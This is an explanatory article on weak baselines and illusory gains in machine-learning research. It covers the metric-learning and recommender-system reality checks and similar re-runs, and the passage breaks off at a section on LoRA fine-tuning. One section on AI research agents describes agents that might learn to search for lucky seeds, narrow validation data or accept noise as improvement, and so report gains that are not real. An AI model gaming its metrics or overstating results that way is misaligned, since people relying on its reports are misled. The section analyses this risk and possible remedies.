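# Weak baselines and illusory progress in machine-learning research, and what they predict about AI research agents

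## What a baseline comparison shows and why research agents raise the question

In machine learning, programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most research papers in the field propose a new method and claim that it works better than existing ones. The evidence is usually a table of scores comparing the new method with existing methods, which are called baselines. A weak baseline is one that is outdated, poorly tuned or badly implemented, and beating it does little to support the claim.

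Researchers have sometimes re-run published methods and their baselines under one fair protocol, in studies often called reality checks. Many of the reported gains shrank and some vanished. Language models now run experiments and write up the results themselves, and they learned how to do it partly from the same papers. It is an open question whether they also learned the papers' faults, and the answer matters to anyone deciding whether to believe an improvement that an agent reports.

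### The parts of a comparison

A comparison usually takes place on a benchmark. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four components of a benchmark: a learning problem that defines what the model has to predict, a dataset with a standard split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In the MNIST benchmark, the problem is to recognise a handwritten digit from a small grey image, and the metric is accuracy, the share of images the model gets right.

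Researchers normally divide the data into three sets. They train the model on the training set and use the validation set to choose between versions of it. They use the held-out test set only once, for the final score. Lones (2021) explains in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* why the validation set is needed. People train models in succession and let each score guide the next attempt, so if those scores come from the test set, the test set becomes part of training.

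Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers inside it. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training starts, such as the number of layers or the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights). Tuning a method means trying several hyperparameter settings and keeping the one with the best validation score. The tuning budget is the number of trials or the amount of compute used for this. A training run also starts from random weights and processes the data in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so running the same configuration with a different seed gives a different score. Seed noise is the spread of these scores, usually given as a standard deviation.

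What does the final score measure? For a model $f$ and $n$ test examples it is an average,

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\left(f(x_i), y_i\right),$$

where $\ell$ counts how wrong the model's answer $f(x_i)$ is when the right answer is $y_i$. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat this as an estimate of the expected error, the error the model would make on average over endless new examples from the same source. The estimate is good if the test data are independent of the model, if the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and if there are enough of them.

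Even then, the estimate is for one trained model, while a paper's claim is about a method, which produces a different model for every seed and hyperparameter setting. Most of the problems with baseline comparisons come from this difference between model and method.

Authors have a strong reason to beat the baseline quickly. As Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the field's working rule, a new algorithm is justified largely by outscoring the state of the art on a relevant benchmark. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) more usefully treats the baseline as an experimental control. In a drug trial, the control group should differ from the treated group only in the drug. Likewise, the baseline should differ from the new method only in the idea the paper proposes. If it also differs in three other ways, any of those differences could have caused the gain.

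### What one point has to rule out

Here is an invented results table for a classifier tested on 2,000 images. Suppose the paper prints only the first two columns.

| Method | Test accuracy | Network | Hyperparameter settings tried | Seeds run | Data used for choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 81.0% | small | 1 (published defaults) | 1 | none |
| New method | 82.0% | large | 40 | 5, best one reported | test set |

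A reader of the printed columns sees a gain of one point, which is 20 images. Say the two models disagree on 200 images, with one right and the other wrong. The new model then wins 110 of these and loses 90. If the models were equally good, each of the 200 would be a coin toss, and a split at least that uneven would turn up about 18% of the time. So luck in the choice of test images could explain the point before anyone asks about the other columns. (Lones recommends McNemar's test, which rests on this kind of count, for comparing two trained models.)

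The other columns are worse. Each of them holds a different way for a gain to be illusory.

The baseline ran on its published defaults, which may suit a different dataset. A tuned method can beat an untuned baseline whether or not its underlying idea is any good. A related fault is to leave out a competitor that might match or beat the new method. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) found that automatically built simple baselines matched or beat the published deep-learning method on 12 of 36 tasks.

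Trying forty settings for the new method and one for the baseline gives them unequal tuning budgets. Trying five for the baseline would still be unequal, because the new method would have eight times as many chances. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines from the COSEAL research network, recommends treating the baseline the same way as the method under study. The reinforcement-learning textbook also recommends that authors state the tuning budget.

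Selecting on the test set means using the same score to choose a setting and to report the result, which raises the reported score by an amount that depends on the task. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models and picked the best of 30 random settings twice, once by validation score and once by test score. Picking by test score added between 0.08 and 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and between 1.0 and 1.6 points on MRPC, a much smaller task of spotting paraphrases. The order of the methods hardly changed when all of them were tuned on the test set, and Fregonara and colleagues conclude that the practice is fairly benign if people are open about it. That seems right for a leaderboard where everyone does it. In the invented table, only one row was tuned this way, and on a task like MRPC that alone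 could produce the whole one-point difference.

A single run hides the variation between seeds. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of methods for language-model self-improvement, one method raised accuracy by 4.0 points with one seed and lowered it by 2.8 and 1.0 points with two others. A researcher who ran only the first seed would have had an apparent improvement to publish. The new method in the table had five seeds, but reporting only the highest score is best-of-n selection. This is more misleading than reporting a single run, because the highest of five noisy scores lies above their average even when the method has no effect.

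Last, the new method uses a larger backbone, which is the network that a method builds on. Larger backbones often score higher by themselves. If the researchers changed the backbone and the idea together, the table can't show how much each contributed, yet they will credit the idea in the paper.

Lones discusses a claim almost identical to this one, with 94% accuracy in earlier work and 95% now. He says a fair comparison would require implementing all the methods afresh, optimising each to the same degree, evaluating each several times, and only then applying a statistical test. Most of this work goes into other people's methods, and the amount of it is probably much of the reason authors skip it.

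The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* argues that benchmarks still have value. Absolute scores do not carry over from one dataset to another, but the ranking of popular image models on CIFAR-10 largely agrees with their ranking on the much bigger ImageNet, and the ImageNet ranking held on a dataset designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. However, many groups have had reason to run those popular models well, whereas a one-point gain that a method's inventors report on one dataset has not had that attention from other groups.

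### What a research agent does

A research agent is a language model that uses tools to plan, code, run and report experiments with little human help. Many research agents work in a loop that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made popular in March 2026. In *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), the agent edits one file of training code, trains a small language model for five minutes and checks a validation score. It keeps the edit if the score improved and discards it if not. It runs about a hundred experiments in a night.

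LinkedIn runs a larger system of the same type, also called AutoResearch though its engineers developed it independently, on the models behind its own products. Ray, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle*, describe how it works:

1. An engineer supplies a working model and a research plan, which names the data, the primary metric and a time budget. The plan may suggest directions. If it doesn't, the agent reads the code and the earlier experiments and makes up its own.
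2. The agent proposes changes to the architecture or the training configuration, each with an expected effect and a minimal experiment to try it.
3. Typically four trials run side by side, each on a separate copy of the code that starts from the current best model, the incumbent.
4. When all the trials have finished, a program outside the language model picks the best candidate that beats the incumbent on the metric. If none does, the incumbent stays.
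5. The next round starts, and so on until the time runs out, usually after 48 to 72 hours.
6. The winner then meets the original model on held-out data that played no part in the search.

On that last comparison the system improved 28 of 100 production pipelines.

The sixth step is good practice, and many human papers omit it. It addresses selection on the test set but not the other problems on the list, because the original model got no two-day search of its own. In one case that Ray and colleagues report, the agent widened the two hidden layers of a small classifier from 24 and 12 units to 64 and 32, and the held-out score rose by 1.2%. This gives LinkedIn a better classifier, but as a research finding it would be another example of a gain from a larger backbone. In another case, a recommender of new connections, the agent widened a layer, sampled more neighbours in the network of members,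 averaged four passes of the model and tuned the training, all in one configuration. The main metric rose by 9.3%, but that figure doesn't show which change produced the gain. A tuning-only control, in which the agent may change only hyperparameters, would show how much of it tuning explains.

Every pass through the loop is a baseline comparison in which the baseline is the best version so far. The usual rule for accepting a change is very lax. *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026), which builds on Karpathy's loop, keeps a change if a single run gives a validation score better than the best so far by any margin (lower is better). If none of a hundred changes has any effect, all the scores are draws from the same noise. The first trial then beats the starting score with probability 1/2, the second beats both earlier scores with probability 1/3, and so on. The expected number of accepted changes is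 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101, or about 4.2, and all of them would be due to noise.

Research agents do make real improvements, so the proportion of their reported gains that are real has to be measured. On one benchmark in *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), 60% of the agents' follow-up experiments built on a win that was not real. People will struggle to check such results by hand. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, ran groups of agents on theoretical problems for a few weeks and estimated that fully reviewing the output would take months.

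### From human faults to agents' faults

Human researchers showed these faults, and agents learned from their papers and code. This is the argument for expecting agents to show the same faults.

The premises are reasonably well supported. When researchers re-ran experiments in metric learning and recommender systems, two active areas of the field, with properly tuned baselines, much of the published progress disappeared. The developers of the leading models mostly don't disclose what their models were trained on, but *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented language model, states that academic PDFs made up 13.6% of the model's training text, code from GitHub 6.89%, and a separate collection of preprints 0.86%. Together these sources account for more than a fifth of the total, though the PDFs come from all of science, not just machine learning.

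The conclusion is less well supported. The same training text also contains warnings, in guides like Lones's and in the reality checks. Papers show the finished table and leave out the discarded runs, so a model trained on them gets many examples of one-point gains but few of how people got them. The most serious problem is that an untrained ten-line script would collect the same four false improvements a night if it followed the keep-if-better rule. Finding a human fault in an agent's run log, the full record of its messages, commands, code and results, therefore does not prove that the agent learned it from humans.

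The same behaviour can arise in at least three ways. The model may imitate the thousands of papers it has read in which the baseline runs on its default settings and the new method gets the attention. It may also learn the behaviour from reinforcement learning, which developers use to train agents and which strengthens whatever scored well on the tasks the model attempted. If the score depends only on the final number, a lucky seed scores as well as a good idea, and a model could learn to search for lucky seeds even if no paper had shown it how. Finally, the agent may be following its instructions, because a person asks for an improvement and the acceptance rule keeps anything that looks like one. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) attributes most of its agent's greedy, incremental habits to the keep-or-discard rule and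 a smaller part to familiar literature, though it covers only one agent on one problem.

The routes call for different remedies. To counter the effects of imitation, a developer would have to change what the model learns from, for instance by training it on examples in which the baseline gets a full search and the write-up includes the failures. To counter the effects of reward, the developer would have to change the grading so that a result counts only if it holds up with fresh seeds and against a tuned baseline. Both remedies have to be made in training, but whoever runs the model can change its instructions and acceptance rules in an afternoon. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) took this last approach in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*. They note that loops with a single score are known to inflate it by changing seeds or narrowing the validation data, and they made their agents write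 down a prediction before each experiment, in a record that no one could alter once the run had begun.

A remedy may do little if it targets the wrong cause. If the habit comes from training, a prompt instruction to tune the baselines might improve the report's wording without changing the experiments. If it comes from the acceptance rule, retraining the model would cost far more than changing the one line of code responsible.

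## Re-running metric learning and recommender papers against tuned baselines

Much of the evidence that machine-learning papers rely on weak baselines comes from two re-evaluations of published papers, one on recommender systems in 2019 and one on metric learning in 2020. People mostly cite them for their harsh conclusions, but their designs matter as much, because the two teams made different decisions about what counts as a fair comparison.

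### Where the gains in metric learning came from

Metric learning trains a network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that images of the same class end up close together. Image search systems use this to embed a query photo and return the stored photos nearest to it. Researchers test the network on classes it has never seen. On CUB200, a set of 11,788 bird photographs, the network trains on 100 species and must then group photographs of the other 100. The other two standard datasets are Cars196, with 196 classes of car, and Stanford Online Products (SOP), with about 120,000 product photographs in 22,634 classes.

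Most papers in the field propose a new loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Two old losses are the usual baselines. The contrastive loss works on pairs of images:

$$L_{\text{contrastive}} = [d_p - m_{\text{pos}}]_+ + [m_{\text{neg}} - d_n]_+$$

Here $d_p$ is the distance between two images of one class, $d_n$ is the distance between two images of different classes, and $[\cdot]_+$ turns negative values into zero. Training pulls the first pair together until their distance falls below $m_{\text{pos}}$, and pushes the second pair apart until theirs exceeds $m_{\text{neg}}$. The triplet loss compares an anchor image with one image of its own class (distance $d_{ap}$) and one of another class (distance $d_{an}$):

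$$L_{\text{triplet}} = [d_{ap} - d_{an} + m]_+$$

It drops to zero once the other-class image is further away by the margin $m$.

In the tables published by 2019, newer losses appeared to perform far better than both of these. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim examined the papers and their code to find out why, then re-ran the methods.

Part of the reported progress in metric learning came from changing the backbone, the network that a method starts from. This network has usually been trained on ImageNet already, and some backbones perform better than others before any metric learning. On the CUB200 dataset of bird photographs, a photograph's nearest neighbor shows the same species 41.1% of the time with GoogleNet embeddings and 48.7% of the time with ResNet50 embeddings. A widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet50 and reported large gains over methods that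 had used GoogleNet.

Image preparation differed too. Most papers describe a plain random crop, but the official code for some recent ones used a stronger version that also varies the crop's size and shape. The code for one 2019 paper froze part of the pretrained network during training. Its authors noted in the code that this added 2 points on CUB200, but they didn't mention it in the paper.

Most of the researchers had no validation set. They trained on half the classes, checked the score on the other half at intervals, and reported the highest score, which is best-of-n selection over a run's checkpoints using the test set.

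The metrics also hid problems. Normalized mutual information measures how well clusters of embeddings match the true classes. Untrained networks with random weights score between 73 and 81 out of 100 on SOP because it has so many classes. Recall@1, the share of queries whose nearest neighbour has the right class, is more reliable but coarse. Musgrave and colleagues drew three toy embedding spaces that separated the classes to visibly different degrees, and all three had a Recall@1 of nearly 100%.

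None of this would double a score, yet many papers reported relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss and nearly 50% over the triplet loss, by quoting very low scores for the old losses. Some of those scores seem to go back to a 2016 paper whose implementation used only N/2 pairs from a batch of N images. A batch of 32 images contains 496 pairs, of which that implementation would have used 16. It also set the triplet margin to 1, when the best value tends to be around 0.1. Most later authors copied the numbers instead of running the losses themselves, so scores from one bad implementation served as a baseline for years.

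### One protocol for fourteen methods

The re-run covered 13 losses, plus a version of one of them with a miner, which is a procedure for picking the most informative pairs to train on. All fourteen went through the same steps on each dataset:

1. Every method starts from the same pretrained backbone, BN-Inception, and produces embeddings of 128 numbers. Batch size, cropping and optimizer are the same for all, and so is the learning rate of the network.
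2. The first half of the classes splits into four parts. A trial trains four models, each on three of the parts, and validates each model on the part it did not see.
3. A Bayesian search, which uses the results so far to decide what to try next, runs 50 such trials over the loss's own hyperparameters. It keeps the settings with the best average validation score.
4. Ten new training runs with those settings give a mean score and a 95% confidence interval, so that seed noise does not decide the result.
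5. The second half of the classes provides the test score. The team scored the four models separately and also joined their embeddings into one of 512 numbers.

The search alone comes to as many as 8,400 trained models.

The team also replaced the metric. Suppose a query has $R$ other images of its class in the collection. Mean average precision at R, or MAP@R, looks at the $R$ nearest results:

$$\text{MAP@R} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} P(i)$$

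If result $i$ is correct, $P(i)$ is the share of correct images among the first $i$ results. Otherwise, it is zero. With $R = 10$, MAP@R is 10% if only the first result is correct, 12% if only the first and tenth are, 20% if only the first and second are, and 100% if all ten are. Recall@1 is 100% in all four cases.

The table below gives the measured recall@1 for the joined embeddings and for the best of the twelve newer methods on each dataset. The last two columns show relative gains, calculated from these scores, for comparison with the published claims of over 100% and nearly 50%.

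| Dataset | Contrastive (2006) | Triplet (2006) | Best newer method | Gain over contrastive | Gain over triplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 | 68.1% | 64.2% | 67.7% (multi-similarity with miner, 2019) | −0.6% | 5.4% |
| Cars196 | 81.8% | 79.1% | 85.5% (CosFace, 2018) | 4.6% | 8.1% |
| SOP | 73.1% | 72.7% | 76.2% (ArcFace, 2019) | 4.2% | 4.9% |

The confidence intervals on these scores all extend less than half a point either way. Picking the best newer method after seeing the results slightly favors the newer methods, but the oldest loss in the study still comes first on CUB200. CosFace and ArcFace, which win on the other two datasets, come from face verification. Metric learning papers had consistently left such losses out of their comparisons, although the losses aren't specific to faces.

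Some newer metric learning losses help on some datasets, but by far less than their papers reported. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* therefore slightly overstates its case when it concludes that the trend from 2006 to 2019 is roughly flat. On Cars196, the multi-similarity loss reaches a MAP@R of 28.1%, against 24.9% for the contrastive loss. That is a relative gain of 13%, and the gap is much larger than the intervals of about 0.2 and 0.5 points. On CUB200, however, the multi-similarity loss trails the contrastive loss, 24.7% to 26.5%.

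### A parallel study and a different ranking

Roth, Milbich and colleagues (2020) did a similar study at the same time, in *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning*. They compared 14 losses and four mining methods on ResNet50, averaged five runs, and tuned each loss with a small grid search around the values its inventors had proposed. They too found much smaller differences between methods than the literature had reported. On CUB200, every method scored between 58.5% and 63.1% recall@1, with the contrastive loss at 61.5%.

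Two teams with different backbones, optimizers and tuning methods therefore agree on the main result, but not on which losses are good. Musgrave and colleagues found that the margin loss, a 2017 variant of the contrastive loss, had the lowest recall@1 of the fourteen methods on SOP. Roth and colleagues measured 78.4% for it on SOP, among their highest scores there, and ranked it with multi-similarity as the best on average across datasets.

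The most likely reason is sampling. Roth and colleagues trained the margin loss with distance-weighted sampling, which selects both easy and hard pairs and comes from the same 2017 paper as the loss. Musgrave and colleagues ran the loss without it. In Roth and colleagues' results, the same triplet loss scored 67.9% on SOP with randomly chosen triplets and 77.4% with distance-weighted ones. That 9.5-point gap is larger than the gaps between most of the losses.

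FastAP also looked worse than it is, because of the batch size. It did badly with the standard 32 images per batch, and *A Metric Learning Reality Check* excludes it from the average gains as a poor outlier. In a supplementary run on CUB200 with 256 images per batch, it performed about as well as the other methods. Quoting the main table as proof that FastAP is a bad loss function would repeat the mistake people made when they quoted the 2016 baselines.

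A serious objection to a reality check is that its own protocol is also arbitrary. One fixed protocol will suit some methods better than others, and a method that does badly under it may only have needed a different batch size. This casts doubt on the ranking, but much less on the finding that the old losses are competitive. An ill-suited protocol could equally well have hurt the old losses, and they scored close to the top under two dissimilar protocols.

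Musgrave and colleagues criticized the parallel study by Roth and colleagues for tuning with a small grid search around the published values and for not dealing with the problem of tuning on the test set. Roth and colleagues also introduced a new regularization technique in the same paper, which raised one version of the margin loss from 77.7% to 82.4% on Cars196. That gain deserves the same scrutiny as any other that a method's inventors report.

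Xinshao Wang, a researcher in the field, objected on other grounds in a blog post, *In deep metric learning, The improvements over time have been marginal?*. Wang argues that academic progress is naturally slow and full of flaws, and that some real breakthroughs now look trivial because everybody uses them. Wang's main example is embedding a whole batch of images and then forming pairs or triplets from the embeddings, where people once built separate twin or triple networks. Another is filling each batch with several images from each of several classes, which is now common.

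Wang offers no measurements, and the general point about slow progress could be used to excuse almost anything, but the example is good. The re-run used a contrastive loss formula from 2006 with a modern backbone and batches of eight classes with four images each. Its 68.1% on CUB200 therefore reflects a good deal of progress made after 2006. That progress was in the training recipe, which helps every loss, but the papers credited it to their new losses.

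### Eighteen recommenders, of which seven ran

A year earlier, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) had asked the same question about recommender systems in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* They used the opposite design, re-running each paper under its own protocol and adding simple baselines to the comparison.

The task was top-n recommendation, in which a program uses what a user has rated, bought or clicked to produce a short list of items the user may want next. To avoid hand-picking papers, the team took all 18 long papers from four conferences between 2015 and 2018 that proposed a deep-learning method for this task and evaluated it with the usual ranking or classification metrics. A paper counted as reproducible if its authors supplied working code and at least one of its datasets was available, either with the original split into training and test data or with enough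 information to rebuild that split. If anything was missing, the team wrote to all the authors and waited 30 days. Seven of the 18 papers passed, including one of the seven from RecSys, the field's own conference.

For each of the seven, the team kept the original data, metrics and evaluation procedure, correcting them only where they found a fault. They ran the neural method with the hyperparameters its authors had published. The baselines they added were these:

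- TopPopular recommends the most popular items to everyone.
- ItemKNN recommends items similar to the ones a user already likes, where two items are similar if the same people chose them. UserKNN does the same with similar users.
- P³α takes a short random walk from the user to an item, on to another user of that item, and on to one of that user's items. RP³β does the same but marks down popular items.
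- Two variants of ItemKNN also use the items' content, such as the words in an article.

The similarity in ItemKNN is one line of arithmetic. If $\mathbf{r}_i$ lists which users chose item $i$, then

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{r}_i \cdot \mathbf{r}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{r}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{r}_j\rVert + h}$$

The constant $h$ lowers the similarity between items that few people have chosen, because their overlap may be due to chance. A Bayesian search of 35 trials tuned $h$, the number of neighbours and the other hyperparameters for each baseline and dataset. The original authors had usually tuned their baselines much less. "Neural Collaborative Filtering", for instance, included ItemKNN but varied only the number of neighbours.

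Six of the seven neural methods often scored below the tuned baselines. The table shows one result for each method, on a metric from the paper that introduced it. Higher scores are better on every metric.

| Neural method | Dataset and metric | Neural method's score | Best simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMN | CiteULike-a, hit rate in top 5 | 0.807 | 0.823 (RP³β) |
| MCRec | MovieLens 100K, precision in top 10 | 0.308 | 0.333 (ItemKNN) |
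| CVAE | CiteULike-a, recall in top 50 | 0.077 | 0.184 (ItemKNN with content) |
| CDL | CiteULike-a, recall in top 50 | 0.054 | 0.214 (ItemKNN with content) |
| NeuMF | Pinterest, hit rate in top 5 | 0.702 | 0.711 (RP³β) |
| SpectralCF | MovieLens 1M, recall in top 20 | 0.184 | 0.291 (RP³β) |
| Mult-VAE | Netflix, recall in top 20 | 0.263 | 0.220 (RP³β) |

The margins vary a lot. CDL's score is about a quarter of its rival's, while NeuMF, the main version of neural collaborative filtering, is within a point of its rival. On its other dataset, MovieLens 1M, NeuMF clearly beat all the simple baselines and lost only to SLIM, an older linear model that the team added because so many people had studied that dataset.

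Some failures had causes other than tuning. On the Epinions dataset, CMN beat every personalized baseline, but TopPopular, which the CMN paper had not tested, beat CMN by 0.543 to 0.420. On the MovieLens split that its authors had shared, SpectralCF had recall 50% above the best baseline. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that popular items were over-represented in the shared test set to a degree unlikely under random sampling. When they made a new split by the procedure the paper described, SpectralCF did worse than TopPopular. They asked SpectralCF's authors about this and got no explanation.

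Mult-VAE is the exception and held up fairly well. It beat the simple baselines by 10 to 20% in every comparison. Its lead over a well-tuned SLIM was at most 5%, and it nearly disappeared on the metric both methods were optimized for (0.3756 versus 0.3745 on the Netflix data).

*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) extended the study to two more conferences. This brought the sample to 26 papers, of which 12 were reproducible. The team got no answer to its enquiries about 10 of the other 14. The researchers raised the tuning search to 50 trials and added older machine-learning methods to the baselines. Nearest-neighbour and similar methods beat 8 of the 12 reproducible methods, and adding the machine-learning baselines raised the count to 11. Only Mult-VAE was clearly better than everything else,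 and only on one dataset. The team fitted 41,000 models, using 253 days of computing on a single cloud machine.

Papers written from 2015 to 2018 could have included every added baseline except EASE^R, a linear model from 2019. Training time may be part of why researchers did not tune their neural baselines. NeuMF takes four hours to train on MovieLens 1M, so a single search of 50 trials would take more than a week. That reason doesn't apply to SLIM, which trains in four minutes.

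Weak baselines also spread to later papers. Neural collaborative filtering became a standard baseline, and later neural papers cited their wins over it as progress. Its central idea was to replace a simple dot product of user and item vectors with a small neural network. *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (Rendle, Krichene and colleagues, 2020) re-examined that idea and found that the dot product did substantially better with properly chosen hyperparameters.

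### One old method, run properly

In the studies above, a new method loses to a different, older one. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (Rendle, Zhang and Koren, 2019) provides the clearest case of an old baseline improving through tuning alone, because it reports two scores for the same model.

The model is matrix factorization. It gives every user $u$ a vector $\mathbf{p}_u$ and every film $i$ a vector $\mathbf{q}_i$, and predicts the rating from their dot product plus a term for how generous the user is and one for how well liked the film is:

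$$\hat{r}_{ui} = \mu + b_u + b_i + \mathbf{p}_u \cdot \mathbf{q}_i$$

The benchmark was MovieLens 10M, scored by root mean squared error (RMSE), where lower is better. Between 2013 and 2017, new methods lowered the best published RMSE from 0.7815 to 0.7634. The papers introducing these methods reported an RMSE of 0.8197 for Bayesian matrix factorization, among the worst results in their tables.

Rendle and colleagues re-ran Bayesian matrix factorization and got 0.7633. The correction of 0.056 is about three times the progress reported over those years, and it puts the old method level with the best new one. The version trained by gradient descent also improved when re-run. Other papers had reported 0.8256 and 0.803 for what is essentially one method under two names, and the re-run gave 0.7720.

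For gradient descent, they tried only four regularization values and two learning rates, eight combinations in all. What they did differently was choose that range from experience with the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings that ended in 2009, and use long vectors of up to 512 numbers. Vector length doesn't fully explain the result, since vectors of 64 numbers already gave 0.7756. Knowing where to look seems to have mattered more than the number of trials, which is a problem for any rule that defines a fair comparison as an equal tuning budget.

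The Netflix Prize shows how long it can take to get a simple method right. Contestants kept re-running plain matrix factorization and lowered its RMSE from about 0.94 to 0.8985, though some of the results were measured on a slightly easier evaluation set. In that contest, 0.01 was a large difference. The leaderboard rewarded low error regardless of the method, whereas academic publishing offers researchers very little reward for improving someone else's old method.

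Significance tests did not protect against weak baselines, because variation between runs of one setup doesn't show whether the setup is any good. One paper reported its weak baseline result for Bayesian matrix factorization with a standard deviation of 0.0004, but the result was off by more than a hundred times that amount.

The team reached 0.7485 with features from the Netflix era, such as the date of a rating and which films a user had watched. This result reflects those features as well as tuning, and it also uses information about which films each user rated in the test set, though not the ratings. Using that information followed the Netflix Prize's protocol, and the team found results only slightly worse without it.

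### Were the re-runs fair to the new methods?

Rendle and colleagues concede that the newer methods might also improve with more careful tuning. If so, nobody knows which method is best on MovieLens 10M. But they set out to show only that the published results are not evidence of progress, and that would still be true.

The same concession matters more for the recommender studies, where the baselines got a new hyperparameter search but the neural methods, except SpectralCF, ran on their published settings. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues defend this by saying that the original authors had already optimized those settings for the same data and procedure. That is reasonable, but an unequal tuning budget is the fault they were investigating, and it could affect the results a great deal. *A Thorough Performance Benchmarking on Lightweight Embedding-based Recommender Systems* (2024) cites an experiment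 by Shehzad and colleagues in which the worst tuned recommender beat the best untuned one.

*A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025) tested five recommenders that try to infer what a shopper wants. The paper introducing one of them, DGCF, had reported a recall of 0.179 on the Gowalla dataset, but its code gave only 0.133 with the supplied settings. With settings that another group had found by a systematic search, the same code came close to that group's 0.173. A team that trusted the supplied settings would therefore have understated DGCF's recall by about a quarter. Even with the better settings, DGCF scored below RP³β, which reached 0.183.

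The studies counted a neural method as losing if any of several baselines beat it, but they don't discuss how this favors the baselines. If one neural method and five baselines were all equally good and their scores differed only by luck, one of the baselines would score highest five times in six. Close results like NeuMF's on Pinterest are therefore weak evidence that the neural method is worse, though luck can't explain results like CDL's. But the original papers claimed to beat the state of the art, and a single better existing method is enough to refute that.

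The baselines in the first study won even though they were, if anything, slightly under-tuned. *Where Do We Go From Here?* (2022), a set of guidelines for evaluating recommenders, advises at least 40 trials of Bayesian search. The first study used 35 trials for its baselines, and the extended study used 50.

Using a single protocol for every method, as the metric learning study did, lets readers compare all the methods with one another, but it can handicap a method that needed a different setup. Keeping each paper's own protocol tests the paper's claim under the conditions its authors chose, so they have little reason to object. However, this second design can't rank the new methods against each other, and it keeps any oddities in the original data. It still seems better for checking a single claimed improvement, provided that someone inspects the data split as carefully as Ferrari Dacrema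 and colleagues did.

### What changed afterwards

The recommender-systems conference RecSys opened a track for reproducibility papers in 2020. It published two that year and 22 in 2025. Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, examined 50 papers from the track and found better documentation and more shared code, but little change in experimental method. Only 17 of the 50 re-ran a single earlier work, and most of those changed the set of algorithms in the comparison. Of the 50 papers, 29 did not say how they split their data.

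Ordinary papers changed less. For the 2025 study, Shehzad and colleagues started from 13 papers in top conferences and journals and could get the code of five (38%) to run, compared with 39% in 2019. Each of the five lost to at least one traditional model. The data shared for one method, KGIN, included a music dataset in which the training and test sets had the same interactions for 17,290 of 23,566 users. The KGIN paper also fixed the embedding size at 64 for every method, "for a fair comparison", but the best size differs from method to method, so using the same one for all leaves some of them untuned. At least one of the five papers came out in 2020, barely a year after the first critiques, so its authors may have had little time to react.

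Weak baselines also appear in recent recommender papers. According to *Eval4DiRec* (2026), a framework for testing recommenders based on diffusion models (the technique behind many image generators), Benigni and colleagues re-ran several such methods from the 2023 and 2024 SIGIR conferences. They could fully reproduce few of the results, and simpler baselines often performed better once tuned. Missing baseline code is also still a problem. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce a 2024 paper that left two baselines unchecked because the official repository had no code for them.

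Metric learning has no comparable survey, only individual papers, and they give mixed evidence. *Realigned Softmax Warping for Deep Metric Learning* (2024) proposes a new loss and includes an appendix titled "Reality Check", with ten runs per method and 95% confidence intervals in the style of Musgrave and colleagues. The appendix covers a handful of competing methods, one chosen partly because its code was easy to integrate. *Three Things to Know about Deep Metric Learning* (2024) still takes most competitors' scores from their original papers, the practice that kept the bad 2016 numbers in circulation. But it also retrains its closest competitor with the architectural additions used in its own method, so those additions can't explain the gain it reports over that competitor.

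*Variance & Greediness* (2026) compares losses on a single frozen backbone, using the same optimizer, learning rate and schedule for each. This removes the unequal backbones of the 2010s. The shared settings may still suit some losses better than others, as the batch size did with FastAP.

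## Re-runs in other areas, from image generation to language-model training

In re-runs in several other areas, an old method came near the top once someone tuned it, as in the metric learning and recommender studies. Many of the exceptions come from work on training language models, where groups have re-run the same methods and still disagree about how much of the gain is real.

### Three early cases

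Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) used an automatic tuner to choose the hyperparameters of models that predict the next word of a text. They tuned both the LSTM, a network design from 1997, and newer designs that had reportedly beaten it. The usual score is perplexity, roughly the number of words the model is still choosing between, so lower is better. On a standard newspaper corpus, the tuned LSTM reached 58.3, while the papers behind two newer designs had reported 65.4 and 62.4. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a case where better tuning produced gains that people had credited to network design.

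Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2018) compared seven versions of the generative adversarial network, which is trained to produce images that a second network mistakes for real ones. They gave every version the same architecture and tried 100 hyperparameter settings for each. No version consistently beat the 2014 original. On a measure of the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better, one popular later version did better than the original on photographs of faces (30.0 against 55.0) but worse on handwritten digits (20.3 against 6.8).

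Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) studied domain generalization, where a classifier must handle a kind of image it never trained on, such as sketches when it trained on photographs. They ran 14 algorithms on seven datasets with 20 random hyperparameter settings each. None beat plain training on the pooled data by more than one point on average.

### One learning rate for ten fine-tuning methods

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model a little further for a particular task. A popular cheap way to do it is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains only two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product corrects it:

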